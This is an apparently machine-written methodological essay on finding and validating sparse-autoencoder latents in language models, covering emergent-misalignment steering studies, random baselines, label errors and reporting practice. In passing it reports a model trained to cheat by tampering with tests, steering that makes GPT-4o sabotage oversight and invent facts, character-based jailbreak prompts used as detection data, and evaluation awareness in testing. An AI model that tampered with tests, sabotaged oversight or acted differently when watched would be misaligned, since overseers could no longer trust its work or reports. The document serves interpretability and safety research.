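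Wang and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, used a dictionary of 2.1 million latents for a middle layer of GPT-4o. They measured misalignment by running 44 prompts, such as a question about what the model would do as ruler of the world, and having GPT-4o grade the replies. They narrowed down the dictionary in four steps:

1. They ranked the latents by how much their activation on the 44 prompts rose after fine-tuning, averaged over nine misaligned models, and kept the top 1,000.
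2. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of these at a strength of 0.4, relative to the typical size of an activation vector, and kept the 40 that produced the most misalignment.
3. They steered with each of the 40 at 15 strengths between 0.05 and 0.75, and chose the highest strength at which no more than 10% of the replies were incoherent.
4. They kept the ten latents that had the strongest effect on misalignment.

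This makes 1,600 combinations of latent and strength. The strongest latent was #10, numbered by its rank in the first step, which Wang and colleagues called the "toxic persona" latent. The texts that activated it most were mainly quotes from morally questionable characters. Steering GPT-4o with it made the model answer like a comically evil character, and steering the misaligned models in the opposite direction made them behave better.

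Their procedure limits the choice of strength quite well. All 1,000 latents got the same strength in the second step, and the rule in the third step depends on incoherence, not misalignment.

The procedure gives less protection against quirks in the choice of prompts. The same 44 prompts were used to rank the latents, to choose the 40 and then the ten, and to calculate the reported scores for those ten. Ten of the prompts are about health and only two are open-ended, so a latent that makes the model reckless about health would have had an advantage. The scores of the ten selected latents are probably also a little too high, for the same reason that the strongest correlations shrink on new data.

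Wang and colleagues used the unsteered model as a baseline. They don't mention random latents in their description of the steering method, although the other 960 latents from the second step could have served as a similar comparison. A chart of all 1,000 effects would show how far latent #10 stands out from other latents that fine-tuning had strengthened.

Such a comparison would help interpret the weaker latents among the ten. Several have labels related to sarcasm, but one is labelled "misc. fiction/narration" and another "first person narrative". These may represent characters who misbehave. But the model may also become less careful whenever steering moves it away from its usual role as an assistant, in which case many latents for fiction would have the same effect.

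Activation and effect were also only loosely related in this search. None of the nine latents whose activation rose most are among the final ten. The ranking was still of some use, since four of the ten came from the top 100, where chance would put one on average and four or more only about 1% of the time. But nobody steered with latents ranked below 1,000, so the search may well have missed other strong ones.

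### Tests of latent #10 on other models and data

Wang and colleagues also tested latent #10 in ways that didn't rely on the 44 prompts. In perhaps the most convincing test, they measured how well the original GPT-4o predicted the texts in the fine-tuning datasets. Steering with #10 improved its predictions on every dataset of incorrect advice and worsened them on almost every dataset of correct advice. This test didn't require a language model as a grader, and the result suggests that fine-tuning strengthens the latent because doing so makes bad advice easier to predict.

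They tested the label with 15,000 jailbreak prompts, which try to talk a model out of its rules, and 15,000 ordinary prompts. Another model, o3-mini, picked out the jailbreaks that describe a transgressive character for the model to play. Latent #10 separated the jailbreaks it picked from the ordinary prompts with an AUC of 0.96 and from the other jailbreaks with an AUC of 0.93. The second figure is better evidence for the word "persona", because both groups of jailbreaks try to get harmful answers.

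When they repeated the ranking on 100 examples from each fine-tuning dataset, latent #10 came 58th out of 2.1 million. Three sarcasm latents were also in the top 100, but two of the ten dropped out of the top 1,000. They didn't repeat the steering for this new ranking, so the repeat confirms only the first step.

In another experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4o to cheat on programming tasks by tampering with the tests. This model scored 0% on the 44 prompts, yet #10 was more active in it than in a model trained not to cheat. Steering the original GPT-4o with #10 made it sabotage oversight and invent facts more often, but didn't make it more likely to answer questions that required tools it didn't have.

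In the main experiments, the increase in latent #10's activation perfectly separated misaligned models from aligned ones. But the latent was barely active in some models that became both misaligned and incoherent after a few steps of training on text written by people. It therefore seems to detect one kind of misalignment and miss at least one other.

### OpenAI's later searches

Steering with all 2.1 million latents would take too much computation, and a ranking by activation can miss the latents that matter most. In Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, the ranking instead uses an estimate of each latent's effect, called attribution. For a misaligned reply, let $g$ be the gradient of the model's loss with respect to the activation vector $x$, and let $\bar{x}$ be the average activation vector over many prompts.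 The attribution of latent $i$ is

$$\delta_i = -(g \cdot d_i)\,\big((x - \bar{x}) \cdot d_i\big)$$

The first factor measures how much the reply's likelihood would change if the activation moved along the latent's direction. The second measures how far the activation already lies in that direction. A latent gets a high value only if the model is sensitive to its direction and is already using it. Dupre la Tour and Mossing averaged this product over the prompt's tokens, then subtracted the same quantity for an aligned reply to that prompt.

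The researchers ranked latents by attribution on 35 pairs of replies from a model trained to give false health information, then steered with the top 100. More of these latents changed the rate of misalignment than did the top 100 by activation, and their average effect was larger. Averaging over all 100 latents avoids the inflation that comes from selecting the one with the best score. The charts also show the typical range of effects for random latents. The post doesn't say whether the steering used new prompts.

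Their second experiment, which is close to the invented team's question, uses 148 pairs of replies to study a model that sometimes validates a user's beliefs when it shouldn't. The same latent had the highest attribution in both experiments, and it also had the strongest steering effect in both. Steering with it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. They labelled it "provocative" because it responds to heated political argument and makes the model's replies more inflammatory.

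The same latent is unlikely to have come first in both experiments by chance, but it could have done so because it disrupts many kinds of behaviour. Steering with it on tasks unrelated to provocation, such as translation or arithmetic, would show how specific its effect is.

OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, also from December 2025, returns to the original method but tests the other end of the ranking, the 1,000 latents whose activation fell the most after training on bad advice. Using a fixed strength of 0.4 instead of trying 15 strengths per latent leaves fewer chances for a good result by luck, but it may understate the effect of a latent that needs a different strength.

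The latent whose activation had fallen the most, #-1, was also the best at making the misaligned models behave well again. Steering with it brought misalignment and incoherence below 1% in all of them. If the ranking had nothing to do with the effect of steering, the first of 1,000 latents would have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of having the largest effect. #-1 is therefore much more convincing than a latent with an equally large effect from the middle of the list.

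The other latents among the ten strongest don't have this advantage. Several have labels related to giving advice, which fits the idea that they belong to a helpful assistant, but others have labels such as "sad news" and "formal documentation". These might only make the model's tone more sober. Steering with random latents would show how easily a misaligned model returns to normal, but OpenAI doesn't mention doing this.

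### Choosing latents by their labels

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) ran a similar search on four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They compared each misaligned model with one trained on good advice in the same field. This comparison should cancel out latents for medicine or law, which either kind of training may strengthen.

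For each of three fields, they kept the 200 latents with the largest difference in activation on 44 prompts from Betley and colleagues. They then read the labels and chose about 30 latents per model by hand, prioritizing labels that mentioned things like jailbreaks, toxicity, manipulation or sarcasm.

Selecting latents by their labels leaves far fewer to steer. Because the selection comes first, steering then also tests the labels. However, another researcher might have chosen different latents, and this method can't find latents that cause misalignment unless their labels suggest it. Wang and colleagues steered with all of their 1,000 latents, which is how they found the ones for fiction and first-person narrative.

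Vetter and colleagues also gave themselves more freedom in choosing the intervention strength. For each latent, they reported the strength that produced the most misalignment while keeping incoherence at or below 10%, and they tried extra strengths for latents that looked promising. They found that 25 of 126 latents induced misalignment. The latent with the largest effect, in Gemma 3 27B, caused misalignment in 62% of replies, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning.

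Their random baseline shows that these extra chances explain little of the result. They steered with 50 random latents per model, drawn from the same pool of strongly shifted latents, and again recorded the best coherent result for each:

| Model | Average best misalignment rate, chosen latents | Average best misalignment rate, random latents |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.63% | 0.06% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.22% | 0.06% |
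| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.28% | 0.20% |

Steering with an arbitrary latent almost never produces coherent malicious replies, at least in these models. The same may be true of GPT-4o, which would remove one doubt about latent #10. The comparison doesn't include Gemma 3 27B, the model with the most striking latent.

The random latents also give some idea of what the selection by label missed. In Gemma 2 and Llama, none of the 50 can have reached a misalignment rate of 5%, because their rates add up to only 3%. But a sample of 50 is too small to rule out that about one in 20 latents in the pool would reach that rate.

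The latents that were best at causing misalignment weren't always good at suppressing it. In Qwen and Gemma 2, the latent that caused it most strongly failed to realign models across the three fields. The random baseline covered only inducing misalignment. Suppression needs a separate baseline because a briefly fine-tuned model may easily lose its new behavior under intervention.

The four searches differ in what they fixed and what they compared:

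| Search | Latents steered | Strength | Prompts | Random latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 1,000, then 40 | 0.4, then the highest coherent strength | The same 44 for selection and testing | None described |
| Dupre la Tour and Mossing | Top 100 by attribution | Not stated | Unclear whether testing used new ones | Typical range shown |
| OpenAI | 1,000 | 0.4 | A small set of open-ended prompts | None described |
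| Vetter and colleagues | About 30 per model | The coherent strength with the most misalignment | 44 for selection, 8 for testing | 50 in each of three models |

### Why association can't predict the effect

Vetter and colleagues found no correlation between how much a latent's activation had shifted and how well it worked for steering. This can happen because, as Guo and colleagues proved, recorded activations and outputs can't determine the effect of an intervention that moves activations outside their natural variation.

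A driver who records the altitude along a mountain road can calculate how steep the road is, but not how steep the slope beside it is. Similarly, a team that only observes latents in ordinary text usually can't calculate the effect of steering one of them, because many latents rise and fall together in that text and steering moves only one.

The proof compares two models. Let $F(x)$ be the model's output for activation $x$, and let $\zeta$ be a direction at right angles to every difference between naturally occurring activations. Now define a second model, where $x_1$ is any natural activation:

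$$F_\zeta(x) = F(x) + \zeta \cdot (x - x_1)$$

The added term is always zero on natural prompts, so the two models give the same outputs, and every correlation, p-value or classifier is the same for both. But if an intervention changes the activation by $\bar{u}$ on average, its effect in the second model is its effect in the first plus $\zeta \cdot \bar{u}$. This difference can be any number, positive or negative, unless $\bar{u}$ stays within the natural variation.

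Researchers can avoid this problem because they have the network itself. One backward pass, the calculation that training uses to adjust weights, gives the slope of the output in every direction, including directions that no prompt covers. Multiplying the slope by the planned change gives an estimate of the intervention's effect.

Guo and colleagues tested such estimates on GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, each paired with one dictionary. They used 7,063 prompts to select latents for eleven tasks and a separate 1,755 to evaluate them. They ablated the selected latents one at a time and checked whether the probability of the right answer rose or fell. The gradient predicted the direction correctly in 91% to 97% of cases, depending on the model. Predictions based on the association between the latent and the output, which they call the probe-implied change, were correct in only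 17% to 35% of cases.

The second range can fall below the roughly 50% expected from a coin toss because the probe uses only the last token of the prompt. If a latent is inactive there, the probe predicts no change, and Guo and colleagues count this as a wrong answer. In a later analysis, they averaged over all tokens of the prompt, as the invented team does over its replies. Almost none of the predictions were then zero, and their sign agreed with the gradient's in 46% to 84% of cases. Even in this fairer comparison, association was no better than a coin toss for the two Gemma models.

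Estimates of effect size based on association were also too large. For the latents with the strongest associations, the probe's estimate was typically 130 to 400 times the effect of a small amount of steering.

The gradient becomes unreliable when the steering is strong, because it measures the slope only at the starting point. Guo and colleagues checked, for 28 combinations of model and task, whether the latent that the gradient ranked first also had the largest steering effect for its size. It did in all 28 for small steps, in 16 when they added the latent's maximum natural activation, and in five when they added five times that amount. Random guessing would succeed in about three. A team can therefore use gradients to choose candidates, but it still has to run the intervention at the strength it cares about.

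Guo and colleagues also compared ways of choosing up to ten latents to ablate together on held-out prompts. Sets chosen by gradient had a larger effect than sets chosen by correlation in all 28 combinations, and this wasn't just because they changed the activations more. They had a larger effect than sets chosen by difference of means in 24 of the 28, a result that was statistically significant on its own but not after a Bonferroni correction for the five comparisons. Guo and colleagues disclose that they designed this analysis after seeing their main results. Some advantage for the gradient method was to be expected, since the gradient estimates the quantity they measured.

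### Averages that hide subgroups

Suppose steering with latent C raises a score for agreement by 0.3 on average. The score may have risen by 0.3 on every prompt, or risen by 1 on 65% of the prompts and fallen by 1 on the other 35%. If a team reports only the average, readers can't tell which happened.

*An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis* describes two real cases. In one, a latent seemed important for completing sentences about John and Mary like those used in other studies, but it mattered only when the repeated name came first ("When John and Mary", then "John"), not second ("When Mary and John", then "John"). The other case involves steering a model's answers about gun rights. The average effect rose smoothly with steering strength, but a significant fraction of the answers moved in the wrong direction.

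Ablation is especially prone to this, because it changes nothing on prompts where the latent is inactive. If the model is unusually sensitive on the few prompts where the latent is active, multiplying the average activation by the average sensitivity gives the wrong result. Guo and colleagues found that this calculation missed more of the estimated effect than it captured in 17% to 52% of the cases they examined, depending on the model.

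Reporting the spread of the effects along with the average would reveal such cases, though not their cause. In the comments on the post about population statistics, its author warns that trying one explanation after another for the spread would look like p-hacking, or searching the data for a significant result. It's safer to list the subgroups in advance. Wang and colleagues broke down their results by type of behaviour and found that #10 increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, whereas a latent for satire did cause factual errors.

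### A controlled test for the invented team

The main control is to treat random latents exactly like the candidates. If the team tries five intervention strengths for latent C and keeps the best result, it should do the same for every random latent.

The random latents should also change the activations by the same amount as the candidate. In steering, a fixed strength gives every latent an edit of the same size if all the directions have the same length. The size of an ablation depends on how active the latent is, so the team has to choose random latents that are active on about as many tokens as the candidate, and about as strongly. Otherwise the candidate might have a larger effect only because ablating it removes more.

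These controls also matter in safety testing. Suppose a developer suppresses a latent for evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that it is being tested), and the model then behaves worse. The model may have behaved well before only because it recognized the test. But suppressing an unrelated latent might do as much damage, and the developer can't rule that out without also suppressing random latents.

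The team's plan for its 20 candidates could look like this:

| Item | What the team writes down |
|---|---|
| Prompts | 100 new false claims that played no part in choosing candidates or writing labels |
| Comparison | 399 random latents, with edits of the same size |
| Strength | One strength for all latents: the highest at which at least 90% of replies stay coherent for a typical random latent |
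| Main result | The change in how often the model accepts the claims |
| Spread | The share of claims on which steering has the opposite effect, and separate results for geography, medicine and history |
| Side effects | Accuracy on ordinary factual questions |

Setting the strength with random latents prevents the team from adjusting it to suit a favourite candidate. As in the comparison with random networks, the number of random latents limits how small the p-value can be. With 399, the smallest possible p-value is 1/400, or 0.0025. This equals the Bonferroni threshold for 20 candidates, so a candidate passes only if it beats all 399 random latents. Steering with all 419 latents (20 candidates and 399 random) on 100 prompts requires 41,900 replies, which is feasible for most models.

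An open-ended search that steers with 1,000 latents would need 19,999 random ones for the same guarantee. It's more practical to find 20 candidates with gradients or a first round of steering, then run the full test on them with new prompts. For ablations, the team could also use e-values, as Khera did, and stop early when the evidence is clear.

A targeted search may involve only one or two latents, but the team often has more room to adjust the intervention. If steering with a flattery latent has no effect, they can double the strength, steer only during the reply, or switch to ablation. These changes are reasonable, but each is another attempt that the random latents should also get.

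## Reporting the latents that were found

The invented team now has one latent that passed its tests, 19 candidates that failed and almost a million latents that nobody has looked at. If it publishes only latent C, with a few well-chosen texts, readers will learn that the dictionary contains such a latent, but not how common such latents are or how often the team's search leads to a wrong one.

### What a good example proves

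An exemplar latent is one that a paper presents as an example of many others. Exemplars alone don't establish how common clear latents are. Suppose a dictionary has 12 million live latents, and only one in 10,000 has a clear meaning. That still leaves 1,200 clear latents, more than a paper would normally show. If 90% had a clear meaning, there would be 10.8 million to choose from, but the paper's examples would look the same.

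A random sample would distinguish these two dictionaries. If one latent in 10,000 is clear, 50 randomly drawn latents will almost certainly include none. If 45 of the 50 are clear, the share in the whole dictionary is probably between 79% and 96%. Someone still has to decide what counts as clear, and a good label score is a weak criterion. Korznikov and colleagues found that dictionaries with nearly fixed random directions scored almost as well as trained ones.

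Even with a random sample, readers can't work out the error rate of a search unless they know what happened to every latent it returned.

### How Anthropic found its examples

The best-known examples are from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024). Templeton and colleagues introduced their dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet with four latents, which respond to the Golden Gate Bridge, brain science, tourist attractions and transit infrastructure. At that point in the paper, they only wanted to show that interpretable latents exist. They chose these four for their straightforward meanings and warned that the latents weren't representative.

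They found latents mainly through targeted searches with very few prompts, giving the model a phrase and checking which latents were most active on a particular word. For "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the top five latents respond to the bridge itself, the word "bridge" in several languages, phrases containing "Golden Gate", the word "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and famous landmarks. A researcher has to read the labels and texts to decide which is the Golden Gate Bridge latent.

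The most active latents often concerned only punctuation or syntax, so Templeton and colleagues looked for latents that were active on every prompt in a related set and inactive on unrelated prompts. For example, to find latents for a picture of the bridge, they excluded any that were also active on a picture of Taylor Swift.

Many null latents could pass a filter of only a few prompts. But the texts that the paper shows for each latent are a partly independent test, because they come from a general dataset and not from the search prompts. If a latent matched the prompts by luck, the bridge would be very unlikely to appear in nearly all of the texts that activate it most strongly.

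Besides showing exemplars, the paper used Claude 3 Opus to grade the labels of the four latents on about 1,000 activations each. In a separate test, 100 randomly chosen latents were easier to interpret on average than 100 randomly chosen neurons. That comparison supports a general claim about latents and neurons, but it doesn't measure how often the label "deception" is correct.

One test does give a failure rate for a targeted search. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. They could count the misses because the list of boroughs was fixed. If they had searched for a single borough and found it, readers would not have learned that other boroughs had no latent.

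Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that their example of multi-step reasoning is "somewhat cherry-picked." In it, the model names the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, and the five latents whose ablation mattered most respond to Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Lakers. They report that for some other prompts, the most important latents mainly reflected the wording of the input or output. They don't say how many prompts gave each kind of result, so readers can't tell how unusual the Bryant example is.

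One example is close to the hypothetical team's topic. When a user claims to have invented the saying "Stop and smell the roses", Claude normally replies that the saying is old. When a latent for sycophantic praise was set to five times its maximum activation, Claude instead called the user an unmatched genius. This shows that the latent can produce flattery, but not that it is active when Claude flatters people in ordinary use. Templeton and colleagues make the same distinction for their safety-related latents and suggest studying when those latents activate.

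### What the strongest texts leave out

If a latent is active on 1,000 tokens in a sample, its 20 strongest activations are the top 2%. A label that fits only the strongest 10% will therefore fit all 20.

*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* estimates that less than 10% of the Golden Gate Bridge latent's activations relate to the bridge, and that the typical activation would be rated irrelevant to it on Anthropic's own scale. The 10% is an estimate by eye from a chart. But Templeton and colleagues also report that their latents become less specific as activations get weaker, and that this one is weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks.

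They are not too worried about this, because the strongest activations have the most influence on the model's behaviour. A reply to the post similarly suggests weighting each activation by its strength. For example, if 10% of a latent's activations were about the bridge and had an average strength of 30, while the other 90% had an average strength of 1, the activations that fit the label would make up 77% of the total strength.

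The figure that matters depends on how the latent will be used. Anthropic steered with the bridge latent at ten times its maximum activation, and the meaning of its weak activations hardly matters for that use. If a monitor raised an alarm whenever the latent was active, more than 90% of its alarms would be false, assuming the post's estimate is right. A higher threshold would prevent many false alarms but miss some real mentions of the bridge.

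A paper can avoid this problem by showing texts from the whole range of activation strengths and stating what share of activations falls in each part of that range. Anthropic's online browser does show weaker activations. But the post points out that it divides them into evenly spaced intervals of strength without giving these shares, so an interval with 0.4% of the activations can look as important as one with half of them.

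### Instances that a latent misses

A latent's sensitivity is the probability that it is active when its concept is present. Sensitivity can't be measured using only texts that activate the latent, because they exclude cases where the concept is present but the latent is inactive. Templeton and colleagues found sensitivity hard to measure, but they checked that the bridge latent was the most active latent on the first sentence of Wikipedia's article about the bridge in several languages.

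Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, developed a test that doesn't depend on labels. For each latent, they collected 15 short passages that activated it and had a language model write ten similar ones. The latent's sensitivity was the share of new passages that also activated it.

They applied the test to a dictionary of about one million latents for Gemma 2 2B. Most latents did well, but of 1,347 latents with a label score of at least 0.9, 82 (6%) were active on at most half of the new passages, and 23 (2%) on at most a fifth.

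Flaws in the new passages don't seem to explain why some failed to activate a latent. People rated 62 of those passages alongside real examples, without knowing which were which. They judged 79% of the new passages to be indistinguishable from real examples, and gave the same rating to 83% of the real examples.

With only ten passages per latent, some of the 82 low scores may be due to chance. A latent with a true sensitivity of 80% would score 50% or lower about 3% of the time. It would almost never score 20% or lower, so the 23 worst cases are more certain.

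The 6% may also be too low for the whole dictionary. Tian and colleagues started with 10,000 random latents but kept only 2,061, because the others were too rare or didn't respond reliably to shortened passages. They acknowledge that this selection may favour simpler latents. They found that average sensitivity was lower in larger dictionaries.

A team that finds a latent for harmful requests can't conclude that a request is harmless just because the latent is inactive. It first has to measure how many harmful requests the latent misses.

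### The coffee latent and the coffins

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tried to reproduce Anthropic's main results on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. They used public dictionaries of 32,768 latents for each of the model's 32 layers, about a million in total, with labels by OpenAI's o4-mini.

The basic results were consistent with the latents' labels. One latent in layer 18 responded to coffee in English, German and Japanese, and its activation rose as sentences became more closely related to coffee. Steering with it changed the drink the model named as its favourite from a margarita to coffee. Latents for sadness, hypothetical statements and lists also matched their labels.

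Other labels were wrong or incomplete:

| Label (shortened) | What the latent responded to |
|---|---|
| References to coffee (layer 29) | The letters "coff", including in "coffin" |
| The word "Morocco" and related concepts | The letters "mor", including in "morsel" and "morals" |
| Exposure to hazards or influential experiences | The word "exposure", including in photography |
| Drinks, particularly wine and coffee | Words after "cup of" or "drank", including "poison", but not "coffee" on its own |
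| Climate change and its impacts | More than 96% of all tokens |

Steering confirmed the corrected description of the first latent. When Ronge and colleagues suppressed it in a sentence about a funeral, the model used words such as "casket" instead of "coffin".

Most of these examples show bad labels, and the latents themselves may be fine. A latent for the word "exposure" could be useful under that name. Ronge and colleagues describe latents as spurious if they are active on nearly every token. But *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) argues that latents active on a large share of tokens can be meaningful, for example by tracking a token's position in the text. The "climate change" latent may be one of these meaningful latents.

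Their evidence that steering is unreliable is weaker. Mild steering with a tennis latent changed the favourite sport in the model's output from baseball to soccer, and only stronger steering produced tennis. But they show only one continuation for each strength, and sampling was partly random, so any small disturbance might have changed baseball to soccer.

Ronge and colleagues say that their own examples aren't representative either. The failures they found show that some labels are wrong, but not whether 1% or 50% of the million labels are. They argue that even a few easily found failures are a concern if people want to rely on latents for safety. This is a good argument against trusting automatic labels without further checks, but it is weaker evidence against Anthropic's exemplars, which passed more checks and came from a different model with larger dictionaries.

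### One label for many latents

Ronge and colleagues found more than 150 latents with "coffee" in the label across all layers, and five with coffee-related labels in layer 18 alone. They wrote ten words or phrases to fit each of the five labels and measured how strongly all five latents responded. If the labels captured real differences, each latent should have responded more strongly than the other four to its own list. This happened for two of the five lists, compared with an average of one if the labels were assigned at random.

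McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, counted how often labels repeat among 722 hand-labelled latents. The set had only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of the latents shared a label with at least one other. The label "plural nouns" was used for 101 latents.

If $n_a$ of $N$ latents have label $a$, the average uncertainty that remains after reading a label is

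$$H = \sum_a \frac{n_a}{N} \log_2 n_a$$

This is zero if every label is unique. McCann's result was 2.85 bits, so a reader who knows the label is about as uncertain as someone choosing among seven equally likely latents.

These figures probably overstate the problem for an ordinary search. The 722 latents come from two language models and many layers, and a concept that a model represents in 18 layers will have at least 18 latents. Most of the common labels also concern the grammar of nouns and verbs, so the set isn't a random sample of latents. But one location in one model still had ten latents with the label "she".

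The usual label scores can't reveal that a label is too general, because they only test whether it predicts one latent's activations. The label "plural nouns" could score well for all 101 latents that have it. McCann proposes comparing each latent with its most similar neighbours, using texts on which only one of the two is active. If a language model can't use the label to match each text to the right latent, the label is too general.

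A paper that mentions "the flattery latent" should give the latent's number, layer and dictionary, and report how many other latents have a similar label. Otherwise readers may assume the model represents flattery in one place.

### The case for chosen examples

Readers understand what a dictionary can do more quickly from an example, such as a latent that responds to a bridge in photographs and in text in several languages, than from an average score alone.

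Some questions can also be answered with only one good example. In 2024, researchers didn't know whether sparse autoencoders would work on a large commercial model, and a handful of convincing latents was enough to show that the method could find something meaningful there.

Authors can also give readers access to more than the examples in the paper. In Templeton and colleagues' online paper, each latent's number links to a larger sample of its activations. Ronge and colleagues went further with Llama by using Neuronpedia, where anyone can enter new text and steer the model.

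Outsiders can't search Claude 3 Sonnet's full dictionaries, which has made at least one dispute hard to settle. A post on *Scaling Monosemanticity* took 22 safety-related latents from Anthropic's smallest dictionary and found related ones for only seven of them among the published latents of the largest. A reply objected that the published list probably wasn't complete and that searching the whole dictionary would find more, but that nobody could do so without Anthropic's help.

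Authors can make chosen examples much more informative by briefly disclosing how they selected them. *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025), which studies a related kind of autoencoder, calls the latents in its main figure cherry-picked and states that the selection took about an hour. Its appendix shows the first four latents, unselected. One combines two unrelated groups of words, which include "global" and "believe".

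*Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studies a model that predicts protein structure. It explains how the 150 latents were sampled and what score a latent needs to count as interpretable. It also reports an earlier comparison that found no difference and explains why the design was then changed, so readers can judge whether the change was justified.

### A report for the invented team

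The team's report on latent C could contain the following, with invented results:

| Item | What the team reports |
|---|---|
| Latents searched | One dictionary of 1,000,000 latents for the middle layer. Of these, 610,000 were active in at least one of the 1,000 selection conversations. |
| Analyses tried | In a pilot with 100 conversations, the team compared mean and maximum activation and kept the mean. It then ran the planned search once. |
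| Selection rule | The 20 latents with the highest Cohen's d, all of them above 0.5 |
| Failed candidates | Nine fell below 0.5 on the held-out conversations. Ten passed that test but failed the comparison with replies that agree with a true claim. An appendix lists all 19. |
| Held-out effect of C | d = 0.74 (0.43 to 1.05) compared with corrections, and 0.61 (0.30 to 0.92) compared with agreement with true claims |
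| Misses and false alarms | C is active in 142 of 200 agreements with false claims, 64 of 200 corrections and 75 of 200 agreements with true claims. |
| Steering | C raised the acceptance of 100 new false claims from 10% to 31%. The highest rate for 399 random latents was 19%. On two claims, steering had the opposite effect. |
| Texts shown | The ten strongest for C, and 20 drawn at random from all its activations |
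| Random latents | Twenty latents drawn from the whole dictionary, with the same display. Readers who didn't know which latents the team had drawn at random found 13 of the 20 labels accurate. |
| Status | Confirmed: the association and the effect of steering. Exploratory: explanations for the ten latents that failed the second comparison. Not tested: ablation. |

The team uses 99.75% intervals to correct for the 20 candidates. An ordinary 95% interval for the first effect would run from 0.54 to 0.94. The interval for the second comparison goes down to 0.30. C passed the team's planned test, but its true d could be below 0.5.

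C looks worse in the row on misses and false alarms than it does by effect size. The team tested equal numbers of agreements and corrections, but the model normally agrees with only 10% of false claims. In 1,000 ordinary replies to false claims, C would be active in about 71 of the 100 agreements and 288 of the 900 corrections, so only about one in five of the replies that activate it would be agreements.

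So the team can claim that C is more active when the model agrees with false claims, and that strengthening C makes the model accept more of them. It can't call C a reliable detector. It also can't claim that the model's usual agreement depends on C, because it hasn't ablated C.

A report on an open-ended search should also list the other labels the team considered for the latent it selected. A report on a targeted search should list every concept and set of prompts the team tried, including those that produced no results.

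### Questions for a reviewer

Many papers leave out some of this information. A reviewer can ask for it directly:

| Missing information | Question for the authors |
|---|---|
| Size of the search | How many latents, layers and dictionaries did you search, and how many latents did you read about before choosing these? |
| Other analyses | Which scores, prompts or steering strengths did you try and drop? |
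| Failed candidates | What happened to the other latents at the top of the ranking? |
| New data | Did you use any of the test prompts to choose the latent or write its label? |
| Weak activations | What do 20 random activations look like? |
| Sensitivity | On how many new instances of the concept is the latent inactive? |
| Similar latents | How many other latents would fit this label, and why did you pick this one? |
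| Random latents | What happens if you label and steer random latents in the same way? |
| Status of the claim | Did you write down this hypothesis before or after you saw the result? |

For open models and dictionaries, reviewers can answer some of these questions themselves. Pasting "coffin" into a public browser takes less than a minute.

Authors who can't answer may still have found something real. The reviewer can ask them to limit their claim to what they showed, for example that one latent in the dictionary responds strongly to texts about coffee. They would need more evidence to claim that it responds only to coffee or that most latents have equally clear meanings.
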